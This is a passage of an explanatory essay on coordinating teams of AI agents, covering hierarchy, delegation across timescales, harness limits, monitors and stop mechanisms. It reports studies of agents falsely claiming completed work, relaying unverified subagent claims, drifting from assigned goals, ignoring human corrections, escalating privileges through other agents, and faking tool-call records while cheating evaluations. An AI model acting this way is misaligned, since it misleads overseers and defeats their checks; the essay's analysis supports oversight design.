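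Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not of how many more wrong answers the teams gave. Independent teams succeeded on 37.0 per cent of tasks overall, compared with 46.6 per cent for single agents, so their failure rate was only about 1.2 times as high. In the study's statistical model, error amplification had no significant effect on success once the other factors were included.

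In that model, adding agents also tended to make results worse once a single agent's success rate exceeded about 45 per cent, because there was less to gain and coordination still used up part of the budget. The exact figure is uncertain because Kim and colleagues calculate it by dividing one estimated effect by another, and the first, the effect of the number of agents, is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Some results also don't fit the threshold. Decentralised teams improved on single agents by 5.6 per cent in office work, where the single-agent success rate was well above the threshold, while centralised teams did worse than single agents on command-line tasks, where it was well below.

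The statistical model explained a modest share of the variation between configurations (R² = 0.373 on held-out data). A simpler version, using only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reached 0.360, so detailed measurements of how the agents coordinated added very little. The full model was more useful for choosing a structure than for predicting a score. It picked the best of the five structures in 87 per cent of held-out cases, compared with 20 per cent for random choice, though those cases came from the same six sets of tasks as the data used to fit it.

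The 260 configurations used nine models, the newest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. Kim and colleagues also tried frontier models outside that set, and the structures' relative performance stayed consistent. The models of late 2026 are far better at long tasks, and a single agent may now exceed the 45 per cent ceiling on many of the same tests. That would favour one agent for tasks of that size. The study can't show what happens on projects too large for any single agent, such as the Fermat proofs, or in teams of hundreds of agents.

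### Appointing a chief executive

Anthropic tested newer models and larger teams in August 2026, in the same study that found agents cooperate well when they can treat one another as tools. Teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own machine, and the team shared a forum and a code repository.

The researchers tried three sets of instructions. One told the agents only to form teams and work together. Another specified which teams to form, such as programmers, artistic directors and play testers. A third made one agent the "CEO" and told the others to take assignments from it. Anthropic found little difference between them. All three produced bad games, with baffling interfaces and events that moved at the wrong speed for a human player.

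The choice of model had a much larger effect on how the agents worked together. To change shared code, an agent submits a pull request, a proposed change that the team can merge or reject. In teams of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but both merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, but mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents combined a high merge rate with a good deal of work on shared files. These figures are averages over the three sets of instructions, so they don't show whether a CEO helped one model more than another.

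Agents can also form a hierarchy without being told to. Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes 50 agents running GPT-6.1 Sol that spent three hours in Minecraft with the goal of building a thriving civilisation. Ada, the first agent in the directory, became the leader. Others asked her for approval, and she wrote a plan for the colony. The agents set up written rules, permits and a ledger for rations, and exchanged about 5,900 messages. They also stripped nearly all the trees within reach in the first 90 seconds and spent the run in crowded shelters, rationing scarce food. The experiment shows that an orderly chain of command can exist alongside a failing economy, but without a comparison group it can't show that Ada's leadership made things worse.

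### Searching for software flaws

Coordination without a leader did better in another of Anthropic's experiments, in which 45 agents searched 15 open-source programs for security flaws. The agents all had the same instructions, coordinated on a forum and reviewed one another's findings. A separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new, but did not tell anyone where to search. For comparison, the researchers assigned independent agents a part of the code each to search.

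With Mythos Preview, the coordinated team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (about ten per million), and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million (about three per million). However, the researchers had confined the independent agents to core directories, and about half of the flaws the team found were outside them. Within those directories, Anthropic considers the two methods roughly equal in tokens per flaw.

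Much of the advantage therefore came from the coordinated agents' freedom to choose where to look. They moved to code that seemed promising, built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The independent search was still useful, since the larger team missed nine of the 21 flaws it found.

Having someone else assign the search areas can be a handicap in a search like this. The researchers who chose the core directories had to guess where the flaws were before anyone had looked, while the coordinated agents could use early discoveries to decide where to search next. A lead who received frequent updates could have directed them in the same way, but the forum gave every agent that information directly.

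### When hierarchy helps

Simon's idea of a nearly decomposable system explains many of these differences. A lead agent can divide a task well if the parts interact only weakly. For example, one agent can read a company's filings while another reads the news about it, because reading the news doesn't change the filings. In crafting, each step depends on the one before, so dividing the steps among agents adds messages but saves no time. The components of a game fall between these cases. The rules, the map and the interface can be separate files, but a change to one may break the others.

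Mathematics is unusually well suited to layering because Lean gives the parts a fixed interface. Once agents have agreed on the exact statement of a lemma, one can prove it while another uses it in a larger proof, without either reading the other's work. The larger proof doesn't have to change however long the lemma's proof turns out to be. Lean also checks every proof, so a helper can't report a faulty one as a success to the agent above it. The game builders had no equivalent test of whether their game was fun or even playable at human speed.

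A lead also has to contribute something the workers lack. Cursor's planners assigned the hard problems that agents of equal rank had avoided. Kim and colleagues' orchestrators checked the members' findings before combining them, while the independent teams had no such check. The CEO in the game experiment had authority over the other agents, but Anthropic does not describe it as having better information or a better way to judge their work. If a lead runs on the same model as the other agents and knows no more than they do about good games, its assignments may be no better than the ones they would have chosen themselves.

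Even a useful lead adds overhead. In Kim and colleagues' study, centralised teams used nearly four times as many tokens as single agents. A lead also slows down a large team if every decision or result has to pass through it, as happened with Cursor's integrator. The Fermat teams avoided this by keeping the state of the project where every agent could read it. The September agents chose their next statements from a tree, the November agents claimed tasks in a database, and both relied on an automatic proof checker instead of a supervisor's judgement. With shared state and an automatic checker, a lead can concentrate on dividing the problem, which it may need to do only occasionally.

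How much hierarchy a team needs also depends on the model. Cursor's workers could resolve conflicts without an integrator, and Sonnet 5 agents could share files that had caused conflicts between earlier models. A lead needed to prevent such conflicts in one generation of models may be unnecessary in the next. But better models don't make a sequence of dependent steps easier to divide, so an agent crafting a wall in Minecraft should still work alone.

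## Delegating decisions across timescales

A team with shared state and an automatic checker still has to settle which decisions its workers may make alone. The drone designs suggest giving each decision to the lowest layer that has the information, can act before the deadline and can undo a mistake. Decisions that nobody can undo, or that affect the whole team, would go to a higher layer, even if the team has to wait.

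In an invented example, a bank is moving to a new database, and 30,000 of its program files contain queries written for the old one. Twenty worker agents rewrite the files, a lead agent divides up the work, and the three employees who own the project meet once a week. Each worker takes five minutes to make and test an edit, so the team makes 240 edits an hour, or about 40,000 a week.

### Which layer should decide

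A worker that has just read a file has better information about it than the lead, which may have only an hour-old summary, so the worker should choose how to rewrite a query in that file. But the worker can't tell from the file that another worker is about to rename a function they both use. The lead receives reports from both workers, so it should decide on the new name.

Deadlines can move a decision to a lower layer, as they did for collisions in Gat's robot Alfred. In the migration, a faulty test might fill a disk in two minutes, but the lead reviews the work only once an hour. The program that runs the tests therefore has to stop the faulty one.

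Version control, which stores every earlier version of a file, lets a worker undo a bad edit in seconds, but a sent email can't be taken back. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, also distinguishes actions by whether they can be undone. Drafting an email or flagging a database entry needs less control than sending the email, deleting the database or making a financial trade.

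A short calculation shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose the lower layer gets a decision wrong with probability *p* and the upper layer with probability *q*. A mistake costs *L*, and waiting for the upper layer costs *W*. The decision should go up if

(*p* − *q*)*L* > *W*

Suppose the workers judge wrongly 2 per cent of the time (*p*), the lead judges wrongly 0.5 per cent of the time (*q*), and waiting for the lead costs $30 (*W*). If a bad edit costs $5 to find and undo, asking the lead saves 7.5 cents on average, far less than the wait costs. If wrongly deleting the bank's old customer records costs $100,000, asking saves $1,500 on average. But if the lead is no better a judge than the workers, *p* and *q* are almost equal, so asking the lead saves almost nothing and the decision should go straight to the owners.

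Mistakes also become harder to undo over time. A file is harder to restore once fifty other files depend on it. Once the bank has sent customers statements with wrong balances, restoring the old code doesn't correct them. The owners should therefore decide whether to release the new software, even though the workers made each edit in it on their own. The workers can decide much more by themselves if the bank limits its irreversible steps to a few releases and deletions.

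Some decisions are both urgent and irreversible. A drone about to hit a wall can't wait for instructions, so its designers have to choose the response in advance. Tomašev and colleagues call for premeditated responses in urgent cases and allow time to reassign work in others. A software agent can often be prepared to respond by stopping, which a fixed-wing drone can't do in mid-air. But if the agent stops halfway through moving a customer's records between two databases, the databases could end up inconsistent. Engineers can avoid this by grouping the changes into transactions, which either complete or change nothing.

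The rule also works only if someone can recognise a mistake. Tomašev and colleagues make this a condition of delegating, which they call "contract-first decomposition". If nobody can verify a task's outcome precisely, the lead splits the task until each part can be checked by an available method, such as a unit test or a formal proof. The bank, for example, can run an old query and its replacement on the same data and compare the results. Splitting helps less when quality depends on the whole product, as with the browser games that Anthropic's agents built.

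*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how each agent's piece may pass its check while nobody compares the final result with the original request. In the migration, every file could pass its tests while the nightly interest calculation, which uses thousands of those files, runs until noon. Whoever divides the work therefore needs a separate test of the whole.

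The lead's plan also needs checking. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak in which a planner, an executor and a critic worked in sequence. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. The study covers only one pipeline, but it suggests that the bank should test the lead's plan on a few files before all twenty workers start.

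### What a delegation should contain

A drone that may lose contact and a worker agent whose lead may be busy or may have crashed both need more than a goal. The table lists six parts of a delegation, with an example of each for drone teams and for agent teams.

| Part | Search drone | Worker agent in the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Search sector 4 for a person | Rewrite the queries in one folder so that they return the same results as before |
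| Limits | Stay inside the sector and below 60 metres | Edit only this folder, and use only test data |
| Resources | Battery charge down to 30 per cent | Two million tokens and one test machine |
| Expiry | 20 minutes after take-off | Two hours after the assignment |
| Events to report | A person in view, or an area the drone can't enter | A query with no equivalent in the new database |
| If no answer comes | Finish the sector and return to base | Leave that query unchanged and continue with the others |

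Tomašev and colleagues propose that the delegator specify roles, resource boundaries, how often to report progress and which certificates the recipient needs. Certificates matter in the open market they have in mind, where an agent may hire an unfamiliar agent, but a bank that runs all its own agents can test them itself.

They also propose reports at agreed intervals, whereas the table lists events. A team needs event reports so that the lead knows when there is something to decide. Cursor's planners, for instance, had no signal to wake them when their tasks were finished. It also needs regular reports, which show that a worker with no events to report hasn't crashed.

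Making each part a required field exposes omissions. In an illustration by Reid and colleagues, a chatbot passes a contractor's travel request to a booking agent. When the chatbot sends plain text, the agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. When it sends a form with the departure airport and cabin class left blank, the agent stops and asks for them.

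Expiry matters most when a delegation grants authority. An outdated order to search a sector usually wastes a flight, but outdated permission to change the bank's live database could let an agent make damaging changes that nobody would now approve. Reid and colleagues warn of "orphaned instances", agents that keep running after their supervisor has been shut down. They also point out that withdrawing a permission has to interrupt an agent mid-task, since a check at the start would miss the change. If the interruption fails, an expiry time still helps, as long as the database itself refuses the agent's requests after that time.

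A time limit also stops an agent that doesn't accept correction. Reid and colleagues recount an incident from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it over four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Each lost more than eight hours before a person ended the search. A one-hour limit would have prevented most of that loss without anyone having to convince the agents, provided they couldn't renew the task themselves.

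Tomašev and colleagues suggest naming a backup agent in advance, which takes over if the first agent fails to prove its progress by a deadline. If the first agent is merely slow, both may then edit the same files, so its permission to edit should end before the backup's begins. By contrast, two of Kim and colleagues' drones can safely watch the target at the same time during a handover, because their cameras don't interfere with each other.

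Work can also be reassigned too readily. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a task may pass back and forth between barely qualified agents, and propose cooldown periods to prevent this. In control terms, a cooldown period gives the lower layer time to settle. If a new worker needs 20 minutes to read the code and the lead reassigns the folder every half hour, each worker has only 10 minutes to edit.

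The last row of the table has to distinguish between reversible and irreversible actions. A worker that gets no answer to a question about a variable's name can pick one and record the choice. If it has asked to delete customer records, it has to treat silence as a refusal. Tomašev and colleagues do treat silence as consent once a task is complete, letting the result stand unless the delegator challenges it within a set period. That is reasonable while the payment is in escrow and can still be withheld, but a deletion can't be reversed afterward.

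### Why limits belong below the model

A flight controller can limit a drone's tilt to a safe angle, whatever the planner requests. An agent's equivalent is the harness, the ordinary software around the model. The harness determines what actions are permitted and how the system recovers from failures. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* that the model doesn't determine these by itself. The harness can run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with access only to chosen files and networks. It can also withhold permissions and stop the agent when it reaches a spending cap.

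Developers could write the same limits into the agent's instructions, but the agent may lose track of them. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember helped them stay aligned for longer. A permission check doesn't depend on the model's memory, and it is short enough for an engineer to test thoroughly, so it meets the condition that the fast layer be simple enough to predict. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safeguards that include sandboxes for models during research and close monitoring during internal use.

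Limits on one agent are of little use if it can get another agent to use its authority on the first one's behalf. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. An agent without permission for an action asks one that has it, and the second agent treats the request as legitimate. For example, if a worker can't change the bank's live database but the lead can, the worker might get a change through by asking the lead to "run this small fix". Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority at every privileged action, especially after a handoff or a delay, instead of accepting another agent's message as proof.

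An agent should also pass on less authority than it has each time it delegates work. Tomašev and colleagues would let an agent give a subagent only the permissions its subtask needs, such as permission to read certain rows of a table, so an attacker who takes over the subagent gains very little. In high-stakes settings, they would grant access only while the task lasts and withdraw it from every agent in the chain if a monitor detects suspicious behaviour.

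Some limits have to cover the whole team. A cap of $100 per agent allows 1,000 agents to spend $100,000. Likewise, drones can all stay inside the permitted area and still collide.

Permissions can't prevent every harmful action, though. A flight controller limits angles and speeds, which sensors can measure, but an agent with permission to send email can still send a harmful message. For long tasks, OpenAI uses a monitor that reviews all the agent's actions so far, not just the latest one, for signs that the agent is bypassing a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if it was a false alarm. It can detect patterns that no single permission check would reveal, but it can also miss them.

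### Actions taken before a correction takes effect

An agent team keeps acting while someone notices an error, decides what to do and stops the work. The number of actions in that time is the team's exposure:

exposure = actions per second × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop)

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts the output of a research job's models within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If 1,000 agents each took one action every 10 seconds, a rate chosen only for illustration, they would take 3,500 actions in 35 seconds.

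The 35 seconds begin only after someone decides to intervene. If a monitor needs five minutes to notice the problem and a person needs another ten to decide, the total is 935 seconds and the exposure is 93,500 actions. Stopping accounts for less than 4 per cent of that. This team would gain far more from faster detection, or from authority to pause without waiting for a person, than from a faster stop mechanism. Programs the model has already started may also keep running after its output is halted, and their remaining running time belongs in the total.

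Exposure is an upper limit on the damage, since most of these actions may be harmless. If only one of the 1,000 agents is at fault, that agent takes about 94 actions in 935 seconds. The full figure applies when all the agents follow the same faulty instruction.

A layer that decides once a week can't be responsible for catching errors in work that takes minutes. In the migration, the workers make four edits a minute. Suppose the lead tells them to round currency amounts the wrong way and, once the error is found, takes five minutes to decide and 35 seconds to stop the work. If the lead can find the error only at its hourly review, the workers may make about 260 wrong edits. If a test exposes it within five minutes, they make about 40. If only the owners would notice it, at their weekly meeting, the workers may make about 40,000.

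Hard limits can cap the exposure from the most dangerous actions, however long people take to respond. If the harness limits the 1,000 agents to a total of ten changes to live systems in any hour, they can make at most ten in the 935 seconds.

A stop order may also fail to arrive. OpenAI built Control Room to stop the models' output if Control Room itself goes down, so an outage can't leave them running unsupervised. As a result, a fault in the control system can interrupt useful work. That is probably a good tradeoff for research jobs, but it would be a bad one for a drone's flight controller, which has to keep working when the ground station fails.

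### What approvals cost

One objection is that all this slows the team down. If a person spent two minutes approving each of the migration's 240 edits an hour, the bank would need eight reviewers on duty at all times. Their reviews might not make the work safer, either. Tomašev and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests start approving them without real checks. Reid and colleagues conclude that agents can outpace human review, and that oversight has to shift towards automatic guardrails.

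This objection is strong against frequent approvals but weaker against tight limits. A permission check takes a fraction of a second, and a worker inside a sandbox can try many things without asking because it can't reach anything valuable. Limits can therefore replace approvals. If 1 per cent of edits need a person's decision, the bank has about 58 requests a day, or two hours of reviewing. A sandbox still slows work when a task needs something outside it, and someone has to set up the test data and permissions.

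Teams can also require fewer approvals as they gain experience. *Building effective human-agent teams* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a team leader who inherited a large backlog. One set of agents scored the difficulty of unclaimed items, and another wrote code for the easy and medium ones. People first reviewed every decision and marked those that needed human judgement, then taught the agents to refer such decisions to a person in batches. Anthropic widens an agent's authority separately for each type of task, after repeated successes. Some of its teams also cap how much work the agents do in a day, which keeps review manageable but reduces output somewhat.

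Anthropic reports that agents on one team went on to handle 500 bug fixes independently, but gives no error rate and no comparison with a team that kept closer control. Even if all 500 fixes were correct, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At 240 edits an hour, that could mean 34 bad edits a day. The bank could accept this if tests find them and version control can undo them, but not if each one sent money to the wrong account. A new model also needs new trials, since it may not match its predecessor's record.

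Tomašev and colleagues describe a "complexity floor", below which an agent should do a short, predictable and unimportant task itself, because arranging and checking a delegation would take more effort than the task justifies. They also warn that competing agents may skip expensive checks to offer lower prices. They would therefore make some checks mandatory, for example on financial transactions and health data, even when skipping them would be faster.

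### The migration on three timescales

| Typical time between decisions | Who decides | What they decide | When the authority lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | A worker agent | How to rewrite each query in its folder, and whether to keep or undo an edit | After two hours, or at once if the lead cancels the task |
| 1 hour | The lead agent | Who works on which folder, in what order, and how to change shared functions | After eight days, or at once if an owner withdraws it |
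| 1 week | The three owners | The goal, the budget, which version to release and when to delete old records | When the project ends; each release approval covers one version and one day |

The harness sits below all three layers and checks every action against limits that only the owners can change. No agent can renew its own authority. The lead renews the workers' assignments, and the owners renew the lead's. Each assignment lasts somewhat longer than the time between decisions by the layer above, so one missed review or a meeting held a day late doesn't stop the project.

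Leaving the lead unsupervised for as long as eight days is acceptable here only because it can't release software, access live data or exceed its budget, so the worst result is a week of wasted work that the owners can undo. If the lead could delete records, its authority to do so should last minutes and cover a single deletion.

The intervals in the table are for routine decisions, but some problems must be reported sooner. Suppose a worker finds on Tuesday that the new database can't reproduce a report the bank must file by law. The worker leaves the query unchanged and reports the problem at once. The lead has no authority to drop the requirement, so it notifies the owners the same day, pauses work on the folders that depend on the report, and moves the workers to other folders. If the owners don't answer until Friday, the rest of the migration can continue, but the lead can't release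 a version without the report.

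## Where the analogy fails: speed and measurement

The bank's timetable works because every edit takes about five minutes, so each one has settled long before the lead's hourly review. Agents' tasks are often less regular. Suppose nine tasks in ten take 10 minutes and the tenth takes five hours because the worker runs into an undocumented part of the code. In the earlier waypoint example, an interval of five time constants left less than 1 per cent of the gap. If the lead applied the same rule to the average task time of 39 minutes, it would review the work every 3 hours and 15 minutes. The long tasks would still be unfinished, and the workers with short ones would have been idle for about three hours.

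Unfinished work is also less useful to an agent team than to a drone team. A drone that has covered 63 per cent of the distance to its waypoint is closer to it, but a program that is 63 per cent written may not run.

### When the upper layer is the faster one

A drone's lower control loops are designed to run faster than its upper ones. In an agent team, the same AI model often runs every layer, and a lead may spend two minutes writing a new plan that takes a worker five hours to carry out. This reverses the two-speed model, so Tikhonov's theorem does not apply.

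The lead can wait longer between decisions than it has to, but no fixed interval suits tasks of such different lengths. If it reviews the work every hour and changes a fifth of the assignments each time, a five-hour task has a 41 per cent chance of keeping the same assignment through all four reviews.

One fix is to wake the lead whenever a task finishes, which Cursor wants its system to do. With 20 workers and the task lengths above, waiting for everyone to finish would take five hours in 88 per cent of rounds, because at least one worker would have a five-hour task. If the lead wakes at each completion, it makes a decision every two minutes on average, so a five-hour task would be running during about 150 of its decisions. This therefore works only if the lead normally leaves running assignments alone, which is easiest when the tasks interact weakly.

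A team can make progress despite imperfect timing. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a later version of Cursor's system that could coordinate thousands of agents. It ran continuously for a week and made the vast majority of the changes to the browser project. Cursor expected flaws in the code and did not intend the browser for outside use, so mistakes did little harm.

### How often to replan

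Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, tested how planning frequency affects an agent's performance. They had the language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct play Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft, and search a network in which it could see only its immediate surroundings. The agent either never planned or wrote a new plan at fixed intervals, such as every step or every four steps. Across 100 runs per setting, it did best at intermediate frequencies in both environments. In the network search, the agent backtracked most when it planned at every step.

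Paglieri and colleagues explain this with an instability cost:

cost = *k* × *f* × (1 − *Q*)

Here *f* is how often the agent replans, *Q* is the average quality of its plans from 0 to 1, and *k* is a constant. The formula gives the same result for an agent with *Q* = 0.6 that replans every fourth step as for one with *Q* = 0.9 that replans every step, so a better planner can change its plans more often. The formula is conceptual, and the researchers did not measure the quantity it describes. Their environments also paused while the agent planned, so slow planning did not cause the harm it would in a live system.

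Other experiments favour frequent replanning. In *PilotRL* (2025), a smaller language model followed instructions in a grid world called BabyAI. Its success rate fell by 14.96 per cent when it updated its plan every five steps instead of every step. However, the researchers had trained the model with updates at every step, so the longer interval differed from its training. *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (2026) tested a controller that pushes a block to a target and does not use a language model. The controller solved an average of 33.7 of 64 tasks when it replanned every step and 12.9 when it replanned every six steps.

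The results probably differ because "replanning" refers to two activities. The block-pushing controller keeps the same target and recomputes its movements from the block's latest position. This is feedback, like the hovering drone's corrections, and it usually works better when it is faster. An agent in Crafter may choose a different subgoal each time it replans, which changes the target before the lower layer has reached it.

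Agents can also plan the whole task in advance and replan only if a step fails. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with step-by-step planning on about 3,000 questions that required looking up and combining facts. The two methods were equally accurate, but planning ahead used a third to a half as many tokens. The conditions favoured planning ahead, because the facts did not change during the task and failed lookups were easy to detect.

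*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, concludes that the best planning horizon depends mainly on how uncertain the environment is. A complete plan works well if its assumptions still hold when the agent reaches the later steps. The survey counts Otani and colleagues' result as evidence against step-by-step planning as the default, but notes that nobody has yet cleanly tested whether predictability decides which method is better.

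An early plan can also be poor because the agent hasn't seen the environment yet. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), agents completed substantially more subgoals after exploring a website and revising their plan once. The revised plans were less like human plans than the originals were, so the gain came from knowing what the website allowed.

The planner can also wait to replan until its plan no longer fits the situation. *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (2025) proposes a staleness score that measures how much the state has changed since planning. The agent replans when the score passes a threshold, as in event-triggered communication between drones. The score requires a state that software can measure, such as the positions of objects in a room.

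The planner's speed may also change during a project. According to *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026), replanning gets slower and less predictable as the context grows and more agents add to it. An interval that suits the lead on the first day may therefore be too short a week later. The paper proposes a separate controller that decides when to call the planner and sets token and time limits for each call.

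### False reports of completion

Even a lead that decides at the right moment needs to know what its workers have achieved. A drone measures its own position, but a lead often has only the worker's report. *MCAIR* (2026) defines a false report of completion with two values. *E* is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it didn't, and *R* is 1 if its final report claims completion and 0 if it doesn't. The dangerous case is *E* < *R*, when the agent claims to have completed a task it didn't complete. In the hovering example, such a report is like a sensor that always shows the drone at its reference position. The measured error is zero, so the controller makes no correction, however far the wind has carried the drone.

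*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when agents review files. The researchers gave 12 models five tasks, such as a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs, and ran each task 20 times per model. One model refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs. All the files fitted into every model's context window. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it had entered the agent's context.

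Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9 per cent of runs. In 80.4 per cent of those incomplete runs, the agent gave a misleading final response, either claiming a complete review (52.8 per cent) or not disclosing the gap (27.5 per cent). About 55 per cent of all runs therefore ended in a misleading response. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 per cent of the defects the researchers had planted, while agents that opened every file missed 32.4 per cent.

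A second experiment is closer to a layered team. Across 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited delegating parts of the review to subagents. Delegation led to more complete reviews. But when a review with subagents was still incomplete, the lead agent failed to disclose the gap in 83 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The Claude models failed to disclose gaps more often with subagents than without them. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

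These rates don't apply to every task. The researchers chose demanding reviews because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. Newer models have appeared since, but within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more honest about incomplete reviews.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found false reports in customer service too. The data cover 9,876 simulated conversations about flights, shopping and telephone problems, with models from eight families. The agents failed 1,730 times and claimed success in 616 of those failures. If they also claimed success every time they succeeded, about 7 per cent of their success reports were false. A lead that relied on 20 such reports would have a 77 per cent chance of accepting at least one false one, if the errors were independent.

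Asking a second language model to read the record doesn't solve the problem. Advani tested five models as judges with several kinds of instructions. The best scored 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means separating real from false successes perfectly. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages, even when they had the full task specification. A simple statistical classifier scored 0.83 on tasks it wasn't trained on. When it flagged the most suspicious tenth of conversations, it caught 72 per cent of the false successes, but half of its flags were false alarms. CORPGEN's judge was also unreliable when it read only a record of the agent's actions.

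Control engineers can reduce a sensor's random noise by averaging several readings. Averaging doesn't remove an error that is always in the same direction, and a worker agent asked five times whether it has finished may give the same false answer each time.

### Drift from the assigned goal

A worker can also report its actions accurately while pursuing the wrong goal. Arike and colleagues developed a test of this goal drift in *Technical Report* (2025). An agent managing a simulated investment fund is assigned a goal, such as maximising profit, while news and stakeholder messages push it towards a conflicting one, such as reducing emissions. All the agents they tested drifted to some degree in long runs.

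Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. They measured drift as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 (*A* − *M*)/*T*

where *A* is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, *M* is the money in stocks that work against it, and *T* is the total budget. A fund with 70 per cent in the right stocks and 30 per cent in the wrong ones has a drift of 0.3. Over 30 steps under pressure, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, while all the newer models stayed close to zero.

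The newer models did worse when they took over a history in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted from its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. Some other models recognised the right goal but did not fully act on it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the right goal. In a harder version, where the goal changed after 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 did. The failing models often invested new money correctly but kept the unsuitable stocks they had inherited. A similar test in a simulated emergency room suggests that the effect depends strongly on the setting.

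Cursor restarts agents to combat "drift and tunnel vision". Restarting clears the old context, but a new agent that receives the full history may inherit the drift as well. If it receives a summary instead, it may lose important limits. Chen and colleagues cite research in which shortening an agent's context silently removed its safety constraints, because nothing in the task had used them yet. The harness should therefore copy the original goal and limits word for word into every new context, and let the agent inspect the current state of the work instead of relying on its predecessor's account.

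### Why no known bound replaces a stability guarantee

For a stable controller, engineers can often prove a bound of the form

error after time *t* ≤ *C* exp(−*λt*) × initial error + *b*

The initial error fades at the rate *λ*, but disturbances such as wind can leave an error of up to *b*. The layer above can use *λ* to calculate how long to wait and *b* to calculate how much room to leave, as the wheeled robot's planner did with its margin of 0.05.

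Nobody can calculate these numbers for a worker agent. Most tasks have no agreed measure of the distance to a finished result. A program that fails two tests may need a one-line change or a new design. Nothing guarantees that each step brings the agent closer to finishing.

A controller's error shrinks with time, but in the simplest model of a long task, an agent's chance of failure grows. If an agent makes a fatal mistake with probability *p* at each step, independently of the others, it gets through *n* steps with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1 per cent per step, its chance of success is 37 per cent over 100 steps and 0.7 per cent over 500. Real agents can correct mistakes, which improves the odds, but no theory gives the rate at which they do so.

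Chen and colleagues also find that failures don't follow this model. Vending-Bench tests agents on running a simulated vending-machine business, in runs that can exceed 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly connected to a full context window. A planner deciding how much margin to leave needs to know the worst case, and average performance gives little warning of it. Chen and colleagues conclude that no general, validated theory yet explains how agents degrade over long tasks.

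The length of task that models can complete with a 50% success rate has grown roughly exponentially, so a worker that often fails at a task today may soon be reliable at it. Failures would then be rarer, but developers would still have no bound on how long the worker will take or how bad a failure could be. They can estimate both from trials, but the estimates may not hold for a new kind of task.

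### Where an external check restores the error signal

The case for the drone template is much stronger when software can test the result directly. In Advani's data, only the agent could change the records in flight and shopping tasks, and false claims made up 45 and 48 per cent of the failures respectively. In telephone tasks, the simulated customer could check whether the service worked, and false claims made up 3 per cent of the failures. This contrast depends on the telephone tasks alone, which had only 15 false claims, and other differences between the tasks may explain part of it.

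A good check also gives the worker its own fast feedback loop. In the Fermat runs, agents could use the errors Lean reported to correct a proof before anyone else relied on it. Such a check restores the measurement that the template requires, but it doesn't make the timing predictable.

Weak checks protect less than they seem to. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, asks agents to fix real reported software faults and checks the results with a test suite. Chen and colleagues cite an inspection of the successful fixes, which found that 32.67 per cent were for faults whose reports or comments already contained the solution. Another 31.08 per cent passed only because the tests were too weak to verify them. Excluding both groups lowered one leading system's score from 12.47 to 3.97 per cent.

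Agents may also tamper with the evidence. Smyth and colleagues describe agents that attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on an evaluation. Some expected the scorer to read the records of their actions and tested ways to falsify them. At least 96 of about 1,300 records contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Agents therefore must not be able to change the checks or the records the checks rely on.

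Even a check that nobody can cheat may test the wrong thing. Lean checks that a proof establishes a statement as written, but not that the statement expresses what the mathematician meant. In the bank's migration, comparing old and new queries on test data would miss an error that affects only overdrawn accounts if the test data contain none. A separate set of cases that the workers never see would catch some of these errors, but the owners would still have to decide whether those cases cover what matters to the bank.

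### Language models above a fast controller

In *Intelligent Multi-UAV Navigation in ITNTNs*, Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) keep the layers running at very different speeds by leaving language models out of the fast loop. Their simulated drones must reach their destinations without colliding while staying connected to base stations on the ground or to a communications platform 20 kilometres up.

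| Layer | Program | Interval | Time to produce a decision | What it decides |
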